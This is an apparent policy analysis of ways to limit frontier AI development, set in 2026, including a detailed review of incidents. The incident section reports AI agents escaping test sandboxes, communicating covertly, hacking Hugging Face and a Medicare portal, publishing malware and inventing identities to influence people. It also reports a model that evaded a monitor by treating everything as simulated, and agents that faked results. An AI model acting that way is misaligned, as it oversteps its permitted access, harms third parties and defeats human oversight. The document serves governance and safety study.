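Anthropic has begun to limit its own use of new models. On 30 November 2026, it disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, and it will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough in January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, began moving more than 100 others, and restricted its most sensitive models to a separate, tightly controlled group of computers.

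Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the six-week training delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If rivals kept going, a six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

Besides the delay, which affects when it trains a model, Anthropic is experimenting with a limit on what it does with a model afterwards. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Mynavi News reports that the company can still use the model for security and safety research then, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei calls the wait a small first step towards the 60 to 90 days he wants Congress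 to require.

A required wait would slow a runaway loop, in which AI speeds up AI development, far more than it would slow ordinary research. At today's pace, a 14-day wait would make little difference, adding about 8% if a new model took six months to develop. If AI shortened development to two weeks, the same wait would cut the pace in half. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however fast the research became.

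A company could weaken the rule by using older models for research during the wait, by improving a model through many small updates, none of which counted as a major advance, or by using unfinished versions before training officially ended. A law would have to cover these cases without making developers stop after every minor change. Amodei's plan would let the responsible agency extend the wait, which could help if evaluators found something worrying.

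Anthropic can also drop its own limits. Its earlier safety policy required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew its safety controls, but the company removed that requirement in 2026, as Firstpost reported. On the other hand, before the November delay, it had already paused some training that summer after Claude took unauthorised actions, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. These examples show that a leading company can slow down and stay in business, but not that it would keep doing so if a rival were about to overtake it.

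IFP wants the government to prepare for limits without imposing them yet. The government would identify the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. Incentives would encourage any company that crossed a threshold to move staff and computing power into safety research, or into spreading existing AI more widely. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The thresholds would take effect only if automation proved dangerous, so people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could support the same rule.

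Most of IFP's 23 recommendations would help the government find out when such a point had come. They include a law on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that would write guidelines on rapid capability growth. The subsidy for safety research is the weak point, because it would probably not persuade a company to stop if crossing the threshold gave it a chance at a permanent lead. In that case, the government would need the power to forbid the work.

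### Bans on trading, weapons and other businesses

A legislature could instead keep AI developers out of whole industries. A ban on trading would stop a developer from using a superior model to make money on the markets and spending the profits on larger training runs. It would be fairly easy to enforce, since brokers and exchanges keep records of who trades. But the developer could sell the model to a hedge fund for a share of the profits, unless the law also prohibited such deals.

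One precedent is the Volcker Rule, part of a 2010 US law, which bars banks from most trading with their own money. Banks can still hold assets to serve customers or reduce their own risks, so regulators have to judge why a bank made a trade. An AI developer that used its own model to trade might similarly claim to be testing the model or managing its cash.

A ban on making weapons would stop an AI company from openly building drones or missiles. Factories, materials and test sites are hard to hide, so inspectors would have a good chance of catching a large secret programme. Design work is much easier to hide because it could be done on the same computers as ordinary research, and a cyberweapon needs no factory. The ban would also have to say whether a developer could sell AI to defence companies. If it could, a model with a secret loyalty might still end up in military systems. If it couldn't,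 the armed forces might build their own AI, with even less outside scrutiny.

Banning AI developers from other industries would do little to prevent loss of control, because the ban wouldn't constrain a misaligned model that had escaped. It also wouldn't restrict automated AI research, since developers could still build models. It might encourage that research, just as Bell did more telecommunications research after the 1956 settlement kept it out of other industries. The strongest argument for a ban is that it would make it harder for one firm to use its lead in AI to gain control of finance or weapons production.

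### How would an outsider know?

Outsiders can see a company's sales, factories and share trades more easily than which model its researchers are using. They can study released models, but these may be well behind the company's internal ones. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its report on the Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae says METR's figure was higher because METR also counted new models that Anthropic had not released. Someone with only public data could therefore have missed part of the speed-up.

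The simplest remedy is to rely on developers' own risk assessments of internal use, as California's law and Amodei's plan both do to some extent. But thezvi thinks a determined company could probably game any risk report a legislature specified, and says Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and uses another for its real decisions.

Evaluators embedded in a firm can check more than its paperwork. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. It argued that evaluators could see information too sensitive to publish and give the public reasoned conclusions about the risks.

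At Anthropic, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as the firm's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the lowest of three levels and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

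Evaluators with this access could probably tell whether Anthropic was keeping to its 14-day wait by checking which models its researchers used and when. A secret loyalty would be much harder to find, particularly without full access to the model. If the firm disguised its own trading or hacking as a customer's work, evaluators might miss it because they are barred from seeing customer data.

Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises concerns about the evaluators' independence. A government could appoint them instead, as it does bank supervisors. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

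METR's work has shown why access without authority may not be enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote after its November report that Anthropic also seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR could publish its disagreement but couldn't make Anthropic stop. Under Amodei's proposed law, the government could block a model's internal training or use if the risk were unacceptable.

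The public has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought they were the right decision. The same difficulty would arise under any rule on automated research, since the best evidence of a dangerous method may also explain how to use it. Several competing evaluators could see the full evidence in confidence and check one another's conclusions.

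Monitoring data centres would help inspectors find undeclared activity, but it can't easily show what the activity is for. Unless inspectors can read the logs, a thousand copies of a model doing AI research may look much like a thousand copies answering customers' questions. IFP recommends a programme to develop better verification methods, including shared test hardware and a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without the owner's help, which would be essential to check foreign developers that refused to admit evaluators.

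## Which limits would have prevented the AI incidents of 2026?

During 2026, AI models from several leading companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, and some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months. None was a catastrophe, but each is a useful test of whether a proposed limit would have applied to the right model at the right time.

### The incidents

The largest attack began inside OpenAI in July, during a test of how well several models could exploit security flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many copies ran as separate agents, without permission to use the internet or contact each other. They found ways to do both, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to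 the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also took over a research cluster at OpenAI. None of this improved their scores, because most of them already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted.

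OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. In early July, OpenAI's agents caused an outage, and the company rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

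That announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into three organisations; the first break-in was in April. Irregular, a security-testing company, had provided the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

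One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The third broke into a company's application but stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January during a test built by the same contractor. In July, it had mainly blamed the test set-up, because the models had often described the internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. It now concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on.

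Models from OpenAI and Meta also broke into outside organisations during tests at Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) published an account on 4 August. Meta's case was public by 7 August. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was available by mistake. Google also disclosed a breach by a Gemini model during a cyber evaluation, but the table below omits that breach.

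In a test that began on 25 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions, according to EDRM (2026). In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain open-source software. AISI found no resulting harm. It noticed the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August.

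In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, on 19 June, Australian time. The agent was researching public spending on medicine for an evaluation that didn't test hacking, and it broke in after the portal denied it some information. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

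OpenAI's delay in reporting the break-in caused more anger than the damage. The company had documented the break-in by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips, where nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had needed time to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, he said the government would also examine why its own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

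In October, The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website (Willison, 2026). The department processed none of them.

### Testing each limit against the cases

Suppose each of these rules had been in force before the developers trained the models, and that everyone had obeyed it:

- A compute cap bans training above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Sanders-Casar bill would pause development.
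- A capability threshold requires strict containment for any model known to be highly skilled at hacking.
- A release licence requires government approval before the public can use a model.
- Structural separation bars one firm from owning both cloud computing and AI models.
- An activity rule bans internet access while anyone is testing a model.

| Incident | Compute cap | Capability threshold | Release licence | Separation | No internet in tests |
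|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Uncertain: OpenAI gave no compute figure | Uncertain: OpenAI was still measuring the model's hacking ability | No: OpenAI never planned to release the main model | No: OpenAI could still test its own models | Uncertain: OpenAI had blocked access, but the agents got round the block |
| Four break-ins at Irregular (Anthropic) | Uncertain: a smaller model might have managed the basic methods used | Uncertain: the tests were meant to reveal dangerous abilities | No: Anthropic runs these tests before release | No: Irregular was already a separate company | Yes: Anthropic thinks working isolation would have prevented all four |
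| Break-ins at Irregular (OpenAI, Meta) | Uncertain: OpenAI's model exploited only a basic weakness | Uncertain: Irregular was still measuring the models' abilities | Probably not: Irregular tests models ahead of release | No: the mistake happened at an independent contractor | Probably: the models used a connection left open by mistake |
| AISI test (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Uncertain: smaller models might also misuse open internet access | Uncertain: the rule might exempt government testers | No: a government test is not a public release | No: AISI was already independent of both developers | Yes, if the rule covered government testers |
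| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Uncertain: it depends on how large the internal agent was | Uncertain: it would apply only if OpenAI already knew the agent could hack | No: OpenAI was using the agent internally | No: the owner of the data centre made no difference | Uncertain: the task was online research, so the rule might need an exception |

The compute cap's effect is hard to judge because OpenAI described its research model only as similar in scale to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the research model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a cap of 10^25 would have prevented that training run. But on the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, developers could have trained an equally capable model under the cap seven months to two years later.

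A limit on capability would probably have helped most at OpenAI, where the agents reached the internet by combining several previously unknown security flaws. A less capable model would probably have failed to do this. At Irregular, the internet connection was already open, so a much weaker model might have done similar damage.

Isolation, by contrast, would have been enough at Irregular but had already failed at OpenAI. As models get better at hacking, more failures will probably resemble the one at OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

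A stronger activity rule would add live monitoring. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had already used the incident to improve its monitoring when it made that estimate. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the break-ins by its models, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

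It is uncertain whether a capability threshold would have prevented these incidents, mainly because most of the tests were meant to measure how well the models could hack. A developer can't know that a new model has crossed a threshold until it has tested the model, and in these cases the harm happened during testing. Legislators could close much of this gap by presuming that each new model is at least as capable as the last. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. This requirement combines a capability threshold, which determines which models the company must monitor, with an activity rule about how it must monitor them.

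### Why a release licence would have come too late

Under a release licence, a regulator would have no reason to examine a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI would never have applied to release it. The risk assessments in Dario Amodei's plan would happen early enough, but they would have prevented the attack only if the assessors had noticed that the tests were poorly isolated.

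A release licence could also cause more incidents of this kind. A regulator would want thorough hacking tests before approving a model, and developers often switch off safeguards for those tests to measure the model's full ability. The licence would therefore need to come with rules for testing.

Anthropic now asks its outside testers, by default, to run hacking tests without internet access and to verify the isolation before each evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also asks them to tell the model what it may attack, stop any run that goes beyond this, and confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed during the Hugging Face incident were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up about a fifth of the test's 898 tasks.

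### Contractors can add failures as well as checks

Independent testers are supposed to catch a developer's mistakes, but dividing the work can create new ones. Suppose a developer that runs its own tests leaves a dangerous gap in 2% of them. Hiring a contractor might add gaps in another 2%, because each company assumes the other has checked the internet connection. If the contractor's checks catch a fraction r of all the gaps, the remaining risk is

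(2% + 2%) × (1 − r)

With these invented figures, the contractor makes testing safer only if it catches more than half of the gaps. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed the January break-in for more than six months. Because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used Irregular, problems at this one small contractor affected all three. A source told Semafor that Irregular has now cut off internet access for all the models it tests, so the fix covers all three companies too.

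Other outsiders provided useful checks. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. A subsidiary of OpenAI might have had less reason to disclose the breach. AISI found the problem in its own test within three days.

These cases suggest that a law should make one organisation clearly responsible for containing a model wherever it runs. A rule that applied only to the developer's own staff and computers would not have covered any of the break-ins at Irregular. The cases give little support to separating cloud companies from model developers, but they don't show that independent testing is a bad idea.

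### How representative are these cases?

The public knows about these incidents largely because some companies searched for them and chose to disclose them. A company that never looked would seem to have a better record. Anthropic missed the January break-in in its first search and later expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular has not said how many incidents happened in its tests in total. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers, though that count also includes agents that faked results or ignored their users' intentions.

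OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose an earlier episode in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board (Fortune, 2026). Researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations connected to OpenAI, and inferred that employees probably knew. OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after a Reuters story, then said it needed to expand its disclosure practices, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

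Even the independent account of the Hugging Face attack is limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI. Fortune reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the review to roughly the week of the breach. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a sponsor of the superintelligence ban, complains that OpenAI hasn't said how it classified the models under its own capability thresholds. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether a legal threshold would have applied in time.

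The sample is also biased against some limits. All the cases in the table happened during tests. None involved a criminal using a public model to make a weapon, which is the sort of harm a release licence is meant to prevent, or a company using AI to gain unchecked power, which structural separation addresses most directly. The harm was also small, so a rule that would have prevented these break-ins might still fail against a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

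### What the companies gave up

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work after the break-ins. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was responding to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

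OpenAI also kept many Astra workloads paused until they could meet stricter security requirements. It prioritized safety and alignment work when moving workloads to the more secure systems.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a break-in. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August, its cyber evaluations and most of this training had resumed under new controls. In April, before it knew of any break-ins, Anthropic had also frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month to repair them. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including flaws that let a model cheat.

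OpenAI says its measures caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it hasn't said how large they were in total. A two-week pause is about a sixth of a three-month lead, a substantial delay in a close race. The actual delay was probably shorter, since the pause covered only some of the company's training.

Monitoring requires ongoing computation, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computation used to run models) being monitored. A developer with a fixed budget that monitored everything it ran would therefore get about 17% less done. A rival that skipped monitoring would avoid that loss, which is one reason companies might prefer a rule that binds everyone.

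The pauses show that leading companies will sometimes accept delays for safety. But no outsider has measured how much the companies lost through any of these decisions, and companies have reason to describe their losses as large. Most of the restraint also came after a public breach. In May, when only OpenAI's own staff had seen the warning signs, the company kept training and testing. The leaders who handled the July outage, however, didn't know how much their agents had been communicating.

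## What evidence would show which kind of limit works better?

None of the incidents of 2026 involved a weapon or a seizure of power, so they can't settle whether limits on firms or limits on capability work better. Legislators need other evidence, and a simple calculation can show which facts matter most.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that, without new limits, the chance of a catastrophe is 2% from misuse, 4% from loss of control and 2% from a seizure of power. If no two of these can happen together, the total is 8%. These numbers and the effects of the two policies are invented.

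A capability limit halves the risks of misuse and of losing control, but it raises the risk of a seizure of power by a quarter because officials gain new powers to enforce it. A structural restriction halves the risk of a seizure of power and leaves the risk of misuse unchanged. If it makes developers race harder, it also raises the risk of losing control by a fifth.

| Policy | Misuse | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Total |
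|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new limit | 2% | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| Capability limit | 1% | 2% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Structural restriction | 2% | 4% | 1% | 7% |
| Structural restriction with extra racing | 2% | 4.8% | 1% | 7.8% |

The capability limit does much better here, but it may not hold. Suppose it holds with probability q and otherwise leaves the risk at 8%. The expected risk, in percent, is then

8 − 2.5q

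If the structural restriction is certain to hold, the two policies are equally good when q is 0.4, or 0.08 with the extra racing. A failed capability limit could also leave officials with their new powers, which would make the risk after failure 8.5% and raise the break-even values of q to 0.5 and 0.23.

Now suppose the starting risks are 2% for misuse, 2% for loss of control and 4% for a seizure of power. The total is still 8%, but the order reverses. The capability limit brings the risk down to 7%, while the structural restriction brings it down to 6%, or 6.4% with extra racing. If both policies are certain to hold and there is no extra racing, the capability limit is better only when

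misuse + loss of control > 1.5 × seizure of power

Adopting both policies would be better than either alone. If their effects multiply, the total without extra racing would be 4.25% from the first starting point and 4.5% from the second.

### What to look for

Six facts largely determine the real values of these inputs. The table gives an observation on each that would favour one kind of limit.

| Question | Would favour limits on firms | Would favour limits on capability |
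|---|---|---|
| Which route to catastrophe is largest? | Developers or officials use AI to escape normal checks, while misuse stays rare | Outsiders do mass harm with AI's help, or AI systems resist correction whoever owns them |
| How quickly do dangerous abilities spread? | Small developers stay years behind the largest firms | Small developers reproduce dangerous abilities within months |
| Does danger rise sharply at identifiable levels of ability? | Danger depends mostly on how a firm guards and uses its models | Many different models become dangerous at the same measurable level |
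| Does automated research widen the leader's gap? | One firm's internal models pull far ahead of everyone else's | All the leading firms speed up together |
| Does restructuring slow progress? | Separated developers advance more slowly and keep up their safety work | Separation brings more competitors and faster progress |
| Can inspectors verify a limit abroad? | They can confirm who controls a firm but miss secret training | They reliably find secret training in realistic trials |

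### The largest danger

The most direct estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. Under the Delphi method, they answered several times and could change their answers after reading one another's reasons. The average estimate was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for concentration of power and about 17% for misaligned AI.

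If these figures are used as relative weights in the invented example, the capability limit does better, because 21 + 17 is more than 1.5 × 18. That limit would need at least a 0.62 probability of holding to beat a structural restriction that caused no extra racing.

But the survey's uncertainty is large enough to reverse this result. The 95% confidence interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for concentration of power. At 15.1% for weapons and cyberattacks and 24.8% for concentration of power, the structural restriction would work better.

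The survey's categories also fit the example badly. "Concentration of power" included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much milder than a coup. The survey counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The experts gave a further 21.5% to "dangerous capabilities", a category that overlaps with both misuse and misalignment.

Estimates are far lower under a stricter definition of catastrophe. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 1% if AI advances rapidly and 0.08% if it advances slowly.

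Results also depend on who answers. In the institute's 2022 tournament, described by Hadshar, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, and AI experts at about 12%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

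*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the risks may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them.

Current evidence suggests that misuse and loss of control together pose more risk than concentration of power, but the difference is too small to be confident about. A better survey would give one panel a single definition of catastrophe and ask its members to divide the total risk among routes that don't overlap. It could word the questions differently for half the panel to see how much the wording affects the answers.

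Smaller disasters may require different rules. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Neither a compute cap nor an ownership rule would do much about an ordinary error in a power grid's software.

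### Whether danger follows ability

Forecasters expect the danger from biological weapons to jump when AI reaches particular levels of ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

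A model's high test score may exaggerate the danger, because making a weapon also takes practical skill. In 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI models help people with laboratory work. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of outbreak risk after seeing the results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. They thought an outbreak would be only twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

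Safeguards could matter as much as AI capabilities. In another scenario from the biosecurity survey, AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median risk estimate rose to 1.25% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked experts to assume three safeguards: developers kept model weights private, developers protected models against prompts meant to bypass their restrictions, and companies that make synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders. The estimate fell to 0.4%, reversing about nine-tenths of the increase.

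Although these are forecasts rather than measurements, they support a capability threshold tied to safeguards more than an absolute ban, at least for biological weapons. There is less reason to expect a clear threshold for loss of control, since a deceptive model might hide the ability testers are looking for.

Experts broadly accept thresholds as a tool. Participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, such as triggering closer scrutiny, extra safeguards or a pause. This agreement doesn't establish where a regulator should set the thresholds.

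Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with each new generation of models, using harmless tasks that need the same skills as making a weapon. If the success rate jumped at the same level of ability in models from several companies, a regulator would have a natural place to set a limit. If it rose gradually, any limit would be more arbitrary. Similar trials in sealed computer systems could measure how often models try to escape and how often they succeed.

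### Comparing laws with different triggers

The efficiency estimates discussed earlier suggest that dangerous abilities will spread beyond large firms within a few years of first appearing, which weakens both firm-based triggers and compute caps.

Legislators will soon be able to compare triggers in practice, because the European Union decides which developers to cover by their models alone, while California, New York and Illinois also consider revenue. An independent laboratory could test a sample of new models, including models that no law covers, for the same dangerous abilities. It could then count how many dangerous models each trigger missed and how many harmless ones it covered.

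It would count against relying on firm-based triggers if small developers made most of the dangerous models that the rules missed, but would support them if a few large firms made nearly all dangerous models. Researchers could also check whether unusually many developers report compute or revenue just below a threshold, which would suggest that they are avoiding the law.

This comparison would measure coverage better than safety. Developers often sell the same model in all these places, so a strict law in one may change what they do in the others. Catastrophes are too rare to compare by number, and counts of smaller incidents can mislead. New York's reporting deadline will be much shorter than California's, so any difference in the number of reports may be due to the rules rather than the models.

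### Audits of internal use

METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research, but evidence from one company can't show whether a leader is pulling away from its rivals. The leading companies still seem to be only a few months apart.

Evaluators could gather this evidence by working inside at least three developers and taking the same measurements every month. They would compare each firm's best internal model with its best public one, record how much computing power goes to automated research, and measure how long rivals take to match each advance. If the leader's advantage kept growing, the case for limiting internal deployment would be much stronger, though a cap on models' ability to do AI research could also stop that advantage from growing.

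The evaluators would need a common scale for comparing models. In a survey on accelerating AI research, METR (2025) decided against perplexity and asked forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. An audit would need a test that people can actually run, such as a secret set of research tasks.

A randomised trial would give better evidence of how much a new model speeds up research. The developer would randomly assign some research teams its newest model while others kept the previous one, then compare their progress. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research already allows a rough before-and-after comparison, though two weeks is probably too short to show much. The drawback of a longer trial is that the company would have to keep its newest model from some of its own researchers.

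### Studying a real separation

Current evidence suggests that separating AI firms would either have little effect on the pace of progress or speed it up. Higher computing prices might delay developers by weeks or months, while the Bell break-up increased patenting in the affected fields. Neither finding comes from a separation in the AI industry.

If a court or legislature ordered a breakup, economists could compare the separated AI developer with others before and after, as they did for Bell. They should measure the price it paid for computing power, the size of its training runs, how quickly its algorithms improved and how much it spent on safety. They could also study the reverse change through mergers such as SpaceX's with xAI, which joined a developer to a firm planning its own data centres.

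There are so few leading developers that one unusual company could distort the result. The researchers would need to publish their measures in advance so that nobody could pick the most convenient ones afterwards. Slower progress would also be a poor sign if the developer achieved it by cutting safety tests.

### Testing verification

Nobody has shown that either kind of limit can be verified in an unwilling country. Company records may show who legally owns a firm, but not whether a government secretly directs it. Inspectors can count the chips in known data centres, but they may not know about all of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports an eventual worldwide halt. It still lists as open questions which computing power governments would need to monitor during a halt and how to monitor it.

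Forecasters also doubt that governments will agree to such limits soon. Sentinel, a forecasting group, put the chance of an international AI agency that includes the United States and China at 6.6% by 2029. It also gave a 5.2% chance that the US Senate would succeed in pausing American AI development before 2029 without a treaty with China, and 19% with one. These forecasts are about whether governments will adopt limits, while q in the invented example is the chance that a limit holds once adopted, which could be much higher.

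Mock inspections could provide evidence about q. One team would hide prohibited training runs among ordinary work in a cooperating data centre, and another would try to find them. Suppose the inspectors found all 20 hidden runs. At 95% confidence, they might still miss up to 14% of such runs, because

0.86^20 ≈ 5%

The trials would also need to include data centres with no hidden runs, to measure how often inspectors raise false alarms. A hostile government would have more money and time to hide its work than a volunteer team, so success in these trials would be necessary but not sufficient to show that inspections work.

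IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop this technology, along with prize competitions funded by philanthropists. It also wants the United States to prepare verification measures with China through their existing talks on AI. Joint trials would be more convincing than trials run by the United States alone, because both countries would need to trust the results.

### What forecasters expect policies to do

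The Forecasting Research Institute's survey comes closest to estimating a capability limit's effect. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI advances slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it advances rapidly. A limit that turned rapid progress into slow progress might therefore cut the risk by as much as four-fifths, which is more than the cut assumed in the invented example.

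Slow AI progress may have different effects when a government causes it than when researchers run out of ideas. A shortage of ideas would slow every country at once and give no official any new power. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised an earlier round for making respondents choose among only three scenarios for 2030. A world where one country limits AI and another doesn't might fit none of them.

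It is even less clear what a capability limit would do to concentration of power. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that rapid progress would be followed by two more of the largest democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040. That suggests a limit could reduce this risk, whereas the invented example assumes a limit would raise it by a quarter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium under both an international halt and light regulation, and as high if the US government races to build advanced AI itself. These ratings are judgements by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the paper and had already concluded that a halt was the best option.

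Direct forecasts of the effects of particular policies are rare and weak. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports on a two-day workshop with about 20 participants, of whom five or six answered each question on average. Participants thought limits on training compute would raise the chance of there being more than ten frontier developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more compute. The group that discussed this thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh the harm from any extra racing.

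Workshop participants also considered a rule to stop AI agents from sending requests to their own underlying models. They put the chance that such agents would improve themselves repeatedly at 90% without the rule and 67% with it. All these forecasts are more than three years old and predate reasoning models.

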